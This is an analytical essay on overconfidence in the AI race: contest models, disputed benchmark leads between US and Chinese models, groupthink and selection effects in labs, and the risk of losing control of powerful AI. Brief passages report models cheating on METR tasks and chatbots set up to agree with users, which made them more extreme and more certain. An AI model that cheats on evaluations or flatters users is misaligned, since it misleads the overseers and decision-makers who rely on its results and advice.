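Extra confidence makes players spend more when they think their chance of winning is below 50%, and less when they think it is higher. If five players each overestimate their chance of winning by a factor of two, they spend more in total than the prize is worth.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that more overconfidence always brings more players into the contest, even when it also raises spending. Suppose each potential entrant could earn a tenth of the prize elsewhere. Three would enter if their beliefs were accurate, and five would enter if each thought his effort was twice as effective as it was. Each of the five would spend 22% of the prize for a 20% chance of winning it, and so lose 2% of the prize on average.

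Overconfident players can also keep accurate ones from entering. If five players overrate their effort threefold, a sixth with accurate beliefs does best to stay out, because the others are spending so much. A field of rivals may therefore be more overconfident than the people who considered joining it. But if the five were far more overconfident, they would spend less, and the sixth would gain by entering.

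Predicted effort depends on what the player is wrong about. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris cite a 2011 model by Ludwig and colleagues in which an overconfident player underestimates the cost of effort and therefore tries harder. Predicted effort also depends on whether both sides are equally confident. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024) found in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* that, in two-player contests, a player with very low or very high confidence tries less hard than his rival, while a player with intermediate confidence tries harder. People in laboratory contests often spend more than the theory predicts for players with accurate beliefs. Overrating the effect of one's own effort can't explain this in two-player contests, because it would make players spend less.

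Two governments that each think they will probably win an AI race resemble the top row of the table. More confidence could make them spend less but also make them harder to bring to an agreement. Five laboratories that each think they have a reasonable chance of winning are closer to the bottom row, where more confidence increases spending. High spending is therefore poor evidence that rivals are sure of winning. It also does not necessarily mean that they are reckless. A laboratory that believes it is well ahead might use its supposed lead to do more safety testing, even while refusing to share the prize.

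### AI developers' forecasts about themselves

The most direct way to test whether AI companies are overconfident would be to compare their forecasts about themselves with what happened. The known errors go in both directions. Anthropic's usage grew faster than the company had planned for, while OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, reached a billion weekly users later than planned.

Two misses in opposite directions are weak evidence that developers are unbiased. They would happen half the time if developers' targets were equally likely to be too high or too low, and still 32% of the time if four targets in five were too high.

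Plans and targets are also different from forecasts. A company may plan for slower growth than it expects to avoid paying for computers that might sit idle. It may announce a target it will probably miss in order to motivate its staff or attract investors.

Both examples also concern demand for a company's own products, so they are evidence about overestimation rather than overplacement, which matters more in a race.

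Nobody appears to have published a systematic record of AI developers' forecasts about themselves, with stated probabilities and outcomes. To help researchers study racing, the record would need to include each laboratory's estimate of the chance that it will have the most capable model on a given date. Researchers could check for overconfidence even before that date by seeing whether the estimates added up to more than 100%. But the laboratories would first have to agree on how to measure capability.

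## Why it is hard to say who leads in AI

AI laboratories and governments can measure progress in many ways, and different measures often put different rivals ahead. A rival can therefore pick a measure that makes it look good without claiming anything false. Psychologists have found that people do much the same when they rate themselves.

### Definitions that favour the person choosing them

Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects* gives the example of a grandfather and grandson who both drive. The grandfather considers caution the most important driving skill and is very cautious. The grandson values quick reactions and brakes late. Each would call himself the better driver, and each would be right by his own definition.

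In *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation*, Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989) tested this idea by asking students to compare themselves with their peers. The students flattered themselves more on traits that can describe many kinds of behaviour, such as being sophisticated, than on traits with a narrower meaning, such as being punctual. In another experiment, some students listed their own criteria before rating themselves, which made no difference to their ratings. Others had to use another student's list, and they rated themselves lower.

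People may also choose the definition after reaching the conclusion. In the experiments in *Idiosyncratic trait definitions*, participants whom the researchers had led to see themselves more favourably tended to change how they defined the trait.

Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) trace inflated self-views to people's freedom to decide what competence means. The evidence comes from students judging their own characters, not officials comparing countries, but anyone judging an AI race has plenty of the same freedom.

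A self-serving definition does little harm until a contest is decided by someone else's definition. If the two drivers raced each other, quick reactions would probably matter more than caution. The older man could be right about how they both drive and still badly overrate his chances of winning.

### Measures that disagree about the best model

In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from a range of tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research institute. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore both truthfully claim to have the best model, by different measures.

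An index is still ambiguous, because somebody has to decide which tests to include and how much each counts. *Self-Other Biases in Judgments of Ambiguous Performance and Corresponding Ability* (2002) identifies this need to combine many pieces of information into one verdict as a reason performance can be hard to judge. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, has since taken the lead in the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse, so part of the gap comes from the new method.

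Even on a single test, a model's score can vary widely with the software used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well AI models handle unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, used the same software as for other companies' models. It scored 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI had designed for managing long tasks. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one may better reflect what the model can do with suitable tools.

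The research organisation METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most analysts agree that the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, but they disagree about the size of the gap. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, down from a previous 12 to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months, and Tom's Hardware reports that it could grow to nine as the United States tightens its controls on chips.

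Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so comparisons between open and closed models are a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI (2026) found that open models had lagged four months behind closed ones on its index since January, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

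Estimates also differ for the same model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and later GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) tested both models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated a lag for GLM-5.2 from the Artificial Analysis index. The table shows how many months earlier an American model had reached the same level.

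| Basis for the comparison | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek chose to report | 2 months | – |
| Artificial Analysis index | – | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, attacks on simulated networks | More than 7 months | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | – | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 months | 6 months |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked six months more advanced on the tests DeepSeek chose than on those CAISI chose. DeepSeek need not have reported false figures for this to happen, and CAISI got the same result when it repeated one of the company's science tests. On public maths and science tests, V4 Pro scored within six percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited it, or its model may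 have learned to do well on familiar kinds of question.

CAISI had committed itself to a set of tests in advance, which protects against picking favourable results afterwards. But it isn't a neutral judge. NIST, the agency it belongs to, describes it as part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". On the other hand, CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2's hacking skills is the same as UK AISI's on short tasks, so there is no sign there that CAISI exaggerated the American lead. (Britain is an American ally, and a Chinese official might not find its agreement very reassuring.)

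Measuring the gap in months can also make it seem smaller than it is. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. An analyst could fairly describe the same results as a lag of a few months or as a large difference in ability.

### Computing power, energy and adoption

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power vary even more. JPMorgan Chase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) puts data-centre capacity at 53.7 gigawatts in the United States and 31.9 in China, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts American computing capacity at about seven times China's, and 80,000 Hours puts American computing power for AI at about 16 times China's.

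These figures partly measure different things, since a data centre may contain old chips or do work unrelated to AI. JPMorgan Chase also cites an estimate that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle. If that meant 80% of capacity, and every American data centre were busy, the ratio would rise from 1.7 to about 8.

China has a clear advantage in building power stations. The Freedom Frequency reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added about 200. How much this matters depends on whether chips or electricity will limit AI development. An American official could dismiss the advantage because China lacks the chips to use the power, while a Chinese official could expect China to get the chips.

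It is harder to say who leads in using AI. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and China expert, has said China is many steps ahead. Minval Politika's *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ*, a Russian-language account of a Foreign Affairs article, presents the opposite view. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and some small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek had no system for collecting the data it needed.

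The United States also leads in number of users. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. But JPMorgan Chase cites estimates that, by 2025, Chinese and American models had the same number of downloads worldwide. Companies that download an open model can run it themselves, so they aren't counted among the users of its maker's chatbot.

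### Different ideas of what winning means

The two governments also disagree about which of these measures matters most. JPMorgan Chase argues that the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting on cheap models, rapid adoption and the use of AI in manufacturing. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl criticises Washington for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner, since the two countries are following different paths to leadership. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including separate ones to develop AI, to use it in the economy and to use it for national security.

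Two rivals can agree on every measurement and still each conclude that it is ahead. In the table, A is stronger in models and computing power, while B is stronger in energy and adoption. The scores are invented, but the pattern resembles the usual description of the United States and China.

| Indicator | A's score | B's score | Weight A gives it | Weight B gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model quality | 80 | 60 | 40% | 15% |
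| Computing power | 70 | 50 | 30% | 15% |
| Energy | 50 | 70 | 15% | 30% |
| Adoption | 60 | 80 | 15% | 40% |
| **Total with A's weights** | 69.5 | 61.5 | | |
| **Total with B's weights** | 61.5 | 69.5 | | |
| **Total with equal weights** | 65 | 65 | | |

Each rival believes it is eight points ahead, although equal weights would make them level. If both know that the scores predict the winner only roughly, with a standard deviation of 12 points, each gives itself a 75% chance of winning. With square-root utility, each would then settle for no less than 56% of the prize, so no split would satisfy both. If the standard deviation were 20 points, each would see a 66% chance of winning and accept 43%, so they could reach a deal.

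These rivals already have the same evidence, so sharing it wouldn't resolve their disagreement. They differ about what decides the contest, which means they have no common prior and Fey and Ramsay's theorem doesn't apply to them.

The rivals could still settle if they were less sure of their own weights. If each thought there was a 25% chance that the other's weights were right, its estimate of its own chance of winning would fall from 75% to 62%, and it would accept 39% of the prize. The rivals' excessive certainty about their own definitions is therefore a bigger problem than the difference between those definitions.

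There is little direct evidence that governments or their citizens make this mistake. Most Chinese respondents to surveys in 2020 and 2021 overestimated how favourably people in other countries viewed China, but these surveys were about reputation, not technology. The Freedom Frequency cites a survey in which 84% of Chinese people said they were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share, but someone can expect AI to improve life without expecting their own country to build the best models.

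On the American side, JPMorgan Chase describes a widespread belief in some circles that China could imitate but not innovate. It argues that this belief gave policymakers and companies a false sense of security until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model much closer to the American ones than many people had expected. This is better evidence of overplacement, because the belief was about a rival's ability and turned out to be wrong. But the policymakers are unnamed, and nobody had recorded how likely they thought China was to catch up.

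### What unreleased models hide

In practice, rivals have different information, because a laboratory knows about models that it hasn't released and outsiders can't test. CAISI's comparison of the two countries covers only publicly available models. Epoch AI's table lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased and gives it no score.

JPMorgan Chase points out that neither governments nor companies have much incentive to reveal their progress or their difficulties. A laboratory with a strong model might, like a strong state, want its rivals to know about it. But rivals who can use the model can train their own on its outputs, a practice called distillation, so a demonstration that convinced them could also help them catch up. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and that American laboratories now obscure their models' reasoning.

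When rivals hide their models, both can be optimistic about winning even if neither makes a mistake. In the earlier example of two labs with secret breakthroughs, both labs were confident a quarter of the time.

A laboratory could also overlook its rival's unreleased model. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal model four months better than anything they have released, and each compares that model with its rival's best public one. Each will believe it is four months ahead. If each thinks the margin of error is six months, it will put its chance of winning at 75%, and again no deal is possible. Camerer and Lovallo's players made a similar mistake. They knew they had signed up because of their skill but forgot that the others had too.

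The two cases call for different explanations, but an outsider who sees only a confident laboratory can't tell which one applies. It would help to know how often both laboratories are confident at once, which happens only some of the time in the first case and nearly always in the second.

### A lead today and a chance of winning

To estimate its chance of winning, even a developer that knows today's lead accurately must also judge how long the race will last and how much can change before it ends.

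Suppose the gap between two rivals typically moves by six months a year in either direction (one standard deviation), and each year's movement is independent of the last. The table shows the leader's chance of still being ahead when the race ends.

| Lead today | Race ends in one year | Race ends in four years | Race ends in nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 63% | 57% | 54% |
| 4 months | 75% | 63% | 59% |
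| 8 months | 91% | 75% | 67% |

If the leader believes that it is eight months ahead and that the race will end in a year, it will demand 83% of the prize. If its rival also expects the race to end in a year but thinks the gap is only two months, the rival gives itself a 37% chance of winning and will accept 14%. These shares total 97%, so a settlement is just possible. But if the rival expects the race to last nine years, it gives itself a 46% chance and needs 21%, which brings the total to 104% and rules out a settlement. In both cases, the two sides agree that the leader is ahead and more likely to win.

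One important reason people disagree about who leads in AI is that they disagree about how long the race will last. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how some American policymakers came to believe that artificial general intelligence was close and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who believes this should highly value a lead of even a few months. Asia Society argues instead that AI has no finish line and that rivals will copy whatever the leader builds, as the Soviet Union did when it ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years.

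The table also assumes that neither side has an advantage in future progress. The Lowy Institute quotes a writer who warns that China may do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck, unless the United States builds more power stations and revives its manufacturing. A Chinese official who shared this view could accept that China was behind and still expect to win. Past trends don't show which side will progress faster, because Asia Society describes a gap that has narrowed sharply and Tom's Hardware describes one that may be widening.

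### When ambiguity leads to alarm instead

People don't always choose the measure that favours their own side. In an experiment by Dunning and colleagues, students given more criteria for judging themselves were more likely to say that a trait described them, whether the trait was good or bad. The officials Friedman studied had a similar tendency to overrate the chance that a statement was true. An ambiguous question may make it easier to find evidence for whatever answer it suggests. If so, an official whom a minister asks "Are we ahead?" could find good reasons to say yes, and so could a colleague asked "Are we falling behind?"

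The reaction to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how people can cite the same model as evidence for either answer. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes Moonshot's claim that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but was "consistently outperforming other tested models". Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to do well on popular tests.

A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results that both sides could cite. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32%, compared with an average of 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.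 But K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, and finished the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten. The results were preliminary and covered only hacking.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, cited the assessment as evidence that America still led. The day before, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, had said that China's advances left American AI policy at a crossroads. Lutnick was comparing K3 with American models, while the concern about China's progress comes from comparing new Chinese models with older Chinese models.

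When a lead is narrow, it is easy to believe in it and still fear losing it. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reports that the United States is ahead in models and research, but also quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks, who calls the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile". 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and concluding that every month counted. Six to nine months is at the high end of the published estimates, so David Sacks was confident about the lead even though he worried about how long it would last.

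What people say about who leads in AI probably depends on their audience. A company has a reason to choose measures on which it leads when it seeks investment, and to stress its rivals' progress when it asks a government for help or lighter regulation.

Unlike optimism, alarm about a rival's lead makes each side willing to accept less. If A and B in the weighting example each used the other's weights, each would think it was eight points behind and had a 25% chance of winning. With square-root utility, each would then accept about 6% of the prize instead of racing. That leaves ample room for a deal, though fear of the other's lead could still make them race.

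## How groups and organisations inflate confidence

Cabinets, boards and committees usually make the decision to race, and they ought to judge the chance of winning better than one person. Suppose nine advisers each estimate that chance, and each is typically off by 15 percentage points in a random direction. The average of their estimates is typically off by only 5 points. Averaging reduces the error this much only if the advisers make different mistakes and say what they think.

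### Groupthink

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups can make disastrous decisions because of what he called groupthink. He said this happens when "members' strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action" (quoted in Aldag and Fuller, *Beyond Fiasco*, 1993).

Janis developed the idea from four American decisions that turned out badly: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted them with the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, which he thought American leaders had handled well.

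Irving Janis believed that cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Groupthink was more likely if the group was cut off from outsiders, if its members had similar backgrounds and beliefs, or if it lacked an impartial leader or a methodical way of making decisions. Stress also made it more likely, especially when members faced an outside threat and saw little hope of improving on the leader's plan. So did low self-esteem after recent failures. Groups in this state feel invulnerable, pressure dissenters, explain away warnings, and are so sure of success that they make no plans for failure.

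Later tests have supported only parts of the theory. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the case studies and eleven laboratory studies. Cohesion, which Janis thought the most important condition, predicted little, and leadership mattered more. In most of the relevant experiments, groups whose leader pushed a particular solution considered fewer options or used fewer facts than groups with a more open leader, although in one study they considered more options. There was also some evidence that poor procedures led to groupthink. Janis and two colleagues examined 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 and found that worse decision-making went with worse outcomes for the United States, but this doesn't show that a desire for agreement caused the bad decisions.

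Esser concluded that it was too early to say whether groupthink theory was valid. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence "at best, mixed". It hadn't improved much by 2011, when Rose found in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables in nearly forty years.

Case studies of groupthink have the same selection problem as histories of overconfident leaders, because most start from a decision that went wrong. For example, Esser and a colleague coded 88 statements from the official report on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. They judged twice as many to be evidence for groupthink as against it, and the ratio rose during the last day before the launch. Aldag and Fuller object that the study had no comparison group, and that the rise may show only that the officials were converging on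 a decision.

Turner and colleagues found in an experiment that members of cohesive groups were more confident in their decisions and thought them less risky, even though they held back their opinions less than members of other groups. In an experiment by Callaway and Esser, the most cohesive groups were the most confident, but moderately cohesive groups made the best decisions. This result appeared only after the researchers sorted the groups by how cohesive their members said they were. Cohesion may therefore inflate confidence even where people feel free to speak.

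Janis was mainly describing groups that face a threat and avoid thinking about failure. The political scientist Paul 't Hart described a different kind of groupthink, in which a group sees an opportunity for great success and becomes overoptimistic. His example is the Iran–Contra affair, in which members of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, ignoring the risks and trying to anticipate what the president wanted. An AI race could produce either kind, depending on whether a government sees it mainly as a threat or as an opportunity. 't Hart and his colleagues argued that holding members accountable for a decision should help a threatened group but not an overoptimistic one.

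### Discussion among like-minded people

When people who already lean the same way discuss a question, their views tend to become more extreme, even without pressure to agree. This is called group polarisation. In 1961 James Stoner found that groups recommended riskier choices than their members had recommended on average beforehand. Later researchers found that groups that started out cautious tended to become more cautious. A board that already expects to win will therefore probably leave a meeting more confident of winning, while one that expects to lose may become too pessimistic.

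A group can be right to hold a more extreme view than its members held individually. Suppose five advisers each start at 50%, and each reads a report that raises his estimate of winning to 60%. If they read five independent reports, their combined estimate should be 88%, because each report multiplies the odds by 1.5. If they all read the same report, it should still be 60%. A group with square-root utility that mistakes one report for five will demand 78% of the prize when it should accept 36%.

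Group discussion might correct the biases that make individual leaders too ready to fight. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three large experiments. The experiments covered distrust of a rival's proposals and gambling to avoid a loss, both from Kahneman and Renshon's list of biases, and the tendency to assume that a rival's actions are intentional.

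Groups were as biased as individuals, whether they had a hierarchy or decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer applied the findings to Ukraine, suggesting that group discussion would be unlikely to make Putin less willing to take risks after the invasion went worse than he expected.

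None of these biases is overconfidence about winning, so the experiments don't show how well groups judge their chances. But they suggest that adding people to a decision won't remove a bias that most of them share. So a group that distrusts a rival's offers may reject an offer of half the prize even when it puts its chance of winning below 71%.

### How bad news gets lost

People in an organisation may also avoid bad news because it is unpleasant. Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models people whose feelings about the future give them a reason to ignore warnings. In the model, one person's denial makes others more likely to deny bad news if it harms them, and less likely if it helps them.

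Suppose an engineer learns that her company's main project is in trouble. If she accepts the news, she feels dread equal to a quarter of the loss she expects. If she ignores it, she wastes effort worth 1. When her colleagues accept the news, they limit the damage, so she expects to lose only 2. Her dread would then be 0.5, so she prefers to accept the news too. When her colleagues ignore the news, she expects to lose 6 and her dread would be 1.5, so she prefers to ignore it too. The same company could therefore settle into either realism or denial.

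Bénabou also finds that realism and delusion spread downwards from an organisation's leaders. This makes sense if a chief executive's denial can ruin a junior engineer's prospects but the engineer's denial barely affects the chief executive.

Vandepeer (2019), in *Self-Deception and the 'Conspiracy of Optimism'*, gives examples from military organisations. Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq War criticised leaders for "a tendency to focus on the most positive interpretation of events". When the prime minister and other senior figures visited Iraq, they found the situation very different from what they had read in reports. In 2015, a US Army War College report found that the army was demanding the impossible from its units and tacitly encouraging them to report that they had done it. One of its authors said that senior officers reacted with anger and denial, while junior officers thought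 the findings were obvious.

Small omissions can add up as reports move up a hierarchy. Suppose half of the reports from the field are good and half are bad, and each of four levels of command passes on all the good reports but leaves out a quarter of the bad ones. Of the reports that reach the top, 76% are good, even though nobody has written a false one. A leader who treated that figure as the chance of success would turn down an offer of half the prize.

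Vandepeer's examples are mostly failures, so they don't show how often organisations inflate confidence. Leaders can also allow for inflated confidence. An Australian defence minister didn't believe his military's assurances that new F-35 fighters would arrive on time, so the government bought other aircraft to fill the gap, and the F-35s were late. Organisations can also be too cautious. Canadian intelligence analysts, for example, made underconfident forecasts.

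### Choosing the option that looks best

An organisation can become too optimistic even if nobody in it is biased or afraid to speak. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) shows that people who try to choose the action most likely to succeed tend to choose one whose chances they have overestimated.

Suppose a government can choose among ten research programmes, each with a true 50% chance of winning an AI race. Its analysts' estimates of these chances are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The highest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true figure, so the best-looking programme will appear to have a chance of about 50 + 1.54 × 15 = 73%.

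This is above the 71% threshold, so a government with square-root utility that held this belief would turn down half the prize to take what is really an even gamble. The 73% figure is an average. The highest estimate will be above the threshold 58% of the time, compared with 8% for the estimate of a programme picked at random. The table shows how the average depends on the number of programmes and the size of the errors.

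| Programmes to choose from | Errors of 5 points | Errors of 10 points | Errors of 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 58% |
| 5 | 56% | 62% | 67% |
| 10 | 58% | 65% | 73% |
| 20 | 59% | 69% | 78% |

If two rivals both chose this way and each gave itself a 73% chance, each would demand 53% of the prize, so they couldn't settle. The problem is probably worst early in a race, when there are many approaches and little evidence about which will work. Independent advice would help a lot. If nine analysts separately estimated each programme's chance and the government used their average, the errors would fall to 5 points and the best-looking programme would appear to have a 58% chance.

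A government that understood the problem could also correct for it. If it knew that all the programmes were equally good, it would ignore the differences between the estimates. If the programmes' true chances varied as much as the errors in the estimates, it should move the highest estimate halfway back to the average.

Van den Steen assumes that people have different priors, so they see no need for such a correction. Each person thinks his own estimates are right and anyone who disagrees is mistaken. Fey and Ramsay's theorem therefore doesn't apply. Van den Steen shows that the same mechanism makes people too sure of their estimates and too ready to believe that they will outperform others. It also leads them to credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on circumstances.

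### Who founds, joins and leaves an AI laboratory

Self-selection also inflates confidence, because people choose which laboratories to found and where to work. Suppose a hundred engineers each consider founding a laboratory. Each has a 20% chance of success, but their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If only those who put their chances above 30% go ahead, about 16 will, and their average estimate will be 35%. These founders are overconfident because only people who overestimated their chances went ahead, not because they overlooked anything about the competition, as in reference group neglect.

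Employees may select themselves in the same way. Suppose two equally strong laboratories are competing, and everyone joins the one they think is more likely to win. If people's estimates have errors of 15 points, the staff of each laboratory will on average give it a 62% chance. Those beliefs alone wouldn't prevent a settlement, since each side would accept 38% of the prize. But about one employee in six would put their own laboratory's chance above 71%. If the laboratories promoted their most confident people, both could end up with leaders who would reject an even split.

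People also choose jobs for the pay, the location or the colleagues, which weakens the effect. Some may join a laboratory because they are worried about AI and want to make it safer. Researchers could measure the effect by asking people who accepted and people who rejected the same job how likely they thought the laboratory was to win.

Outside critics could correct some of this optimism, because their errors didn't affect the original choice. In the example with ten programmes, an outsider who examined the chosen programme independently would on average put its chance at 50%. Averaging this with the government's 73% would give 62%, which is low enough for the government to accept half the prize. But critics can't make a useful estimate if the evidence is secret. Insiders can also dismiss critics' doubts as uninformed, and sometimes the insiders will be right, since a laboratory may have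 good reasons for confidence that it can't reveal.

AI companies also have plenty of internal dissent. In 2026, employees signed open letters, including "Pacing the Frontier", and some people resigned with public warnings about the dangers of AI. This is evidence against the idea that nobody in these companies dares to disagree. But these protests don't show that staff doubt their company's lead, because an employee can think AI is dangerous and still expect her company to win.

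Resignations may make a company more confident. Suppose employees' estimates of their company's chance of winning average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the least confident fifth leave, the average among those who remain rises to 55%, although nobody has changed their mind. Dissenters who sign a letter and stay don't raise the average.

### Advice from AI systems

Decision-makers who ask AI models for advice could become more confident if the models tend to agree with them. In 2025, the psychologist Steve Rathje and colleagues reported experiments in which people discussed political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence.

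This supports the idea that AI advice can cause overplacement. However, the researchers had set up the chatbots to be agreeable, and the participants were not officials or executives judging their chances in a contest. A minister who asked a model to find flaws in a plan might become less confident.

Relying on a single model could inflate confidence even if its answers never flattered anyone. If nine advisers took their estimates from the same model, they would share its errors, and averaging their views would no longer reduce an error of 15 points to 5. The best-looking of the ten programmes would again appear to have a 73% chance of winning, and all nine advisers would agree on that figure.

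## Overconfidence about controlling powerful AI

An actor that wins a race for territory or a market can usually keep what it has won. The winner of a race to build powerful AI must also control the system it has built, and a developer can be wrong about whether it can do so even if it judges its rivals accurately.

### Finishing first and staying in control

Racing benefits an actor only if it finishes first and then controls its AI system. If that outcome has a utility of 1 and either kind of failure has a utility of 0, the expected utility of racing is p × s, where p is the chance of finishing first and s is the chance that the winner controls its system.

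Suppose a laboratory with square-root utility has a 50% chance of finishing first and, if it does, an 85% chance of controlling its system. It believes these chances are 80% and 95%. The alternative to racing is half the prize, which has a utility of 0.71.

| Errors the laboratory makes | Believed chance of finishing first | Believed chance of control | Expected utility of racing | Smallest share it would accept |
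|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 85% | 0.425 | 18% |
| Only about control | 50% | 95% | 0.475 | 23% |
| Only about winning | 80% | 85% | 0.68 | 46% |
| Both | 80% | 95% | 0.76 | 58% |

The laboratory turns down an even split only if it makes both errors, so correcting either one would lead it to accept. But another laboratory that put its chance of finishing first at 90% would race even if it judged its control correctly, because 0.9 × 0.85 is about 0.77.

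The example also assumes that the settlement is safe. If the rivals agreed to share the benefits but still built the same system with the same 15% risk, half the prize would be worth only 0.60. The risk would reduce the value of racing and settling by the same proportion, so the laboratory would again race if it thought its chance of finishing first was above 71%. Optimism about control therefore matters only if a settlement would make AI safer than a race would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that it would, because a race would leave less time for safety research, draw money away from it and make it harder for the United States and China to work on it together.

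A developer can also accept a lower chance of controlling its AI in exchange for a higher chance of finishing first. Suppose skipping some safety tests would raise its chance of finishing first from 50% to 60% but lower its chance of control from 85% to 70%. Its chance of both finishing first and keeping control would fall slightly, from 42.5% to 42%, so it should keep the tests. But if it is overconfident and believes its chance of control would fall only from 95% to 90%, skipping the tests would seem to raise the combined chance from 47.5% to 54%.

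### Evidence on the illusion of control

Taylor and Brown counted an exaggerated sense of control among the positive illusions. The concept comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, whose paper *The Illusion of Control* (1975) defined it as expecting a higher chance of personal success than the objective odds justify. More broadly, the term means overestimating one's ability to determine or contain events.

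*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes Langer's best-known experiment. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven chose their own card, and the experimenter gave the other 26 theirs. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for an average of $8.67, and the others asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

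Langer also had people bet on who would draw the higher card from a deck. They bet almost 50% more against an opponent who seemed unsure of himself, according to *Illusion of control*, an entry in an online guide to behavioural economics. The opponent's confidence could not affect who drew the higher card.

The lottery result has not held up well. People who chose a card may have liked the player on it or dreaded selling a ticket that then won. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choosing an option rarely made people think they were more likely to win. When it seemed to, it was because some participants had picked an option they already believed was luckier. If this carries over to AI, choosing a safety method won't in itself make developers overrate it, though they may have picked it because they already did.

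The evidence for the effect of early success is somewhat stronger. Langer and a colleague found that people who won more often at the start of a series of chance events thought they were better at predicting them. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a replication database, lists one successful replication, with a smaller effect than expected, and one with mixed results. Rendall and colleagues worry about a similar effect in AI. If developers appear to succeed in making early systems safe, companies and governments may become complacent, as they have about nuclear weapons because nobody has used them in war for so long.

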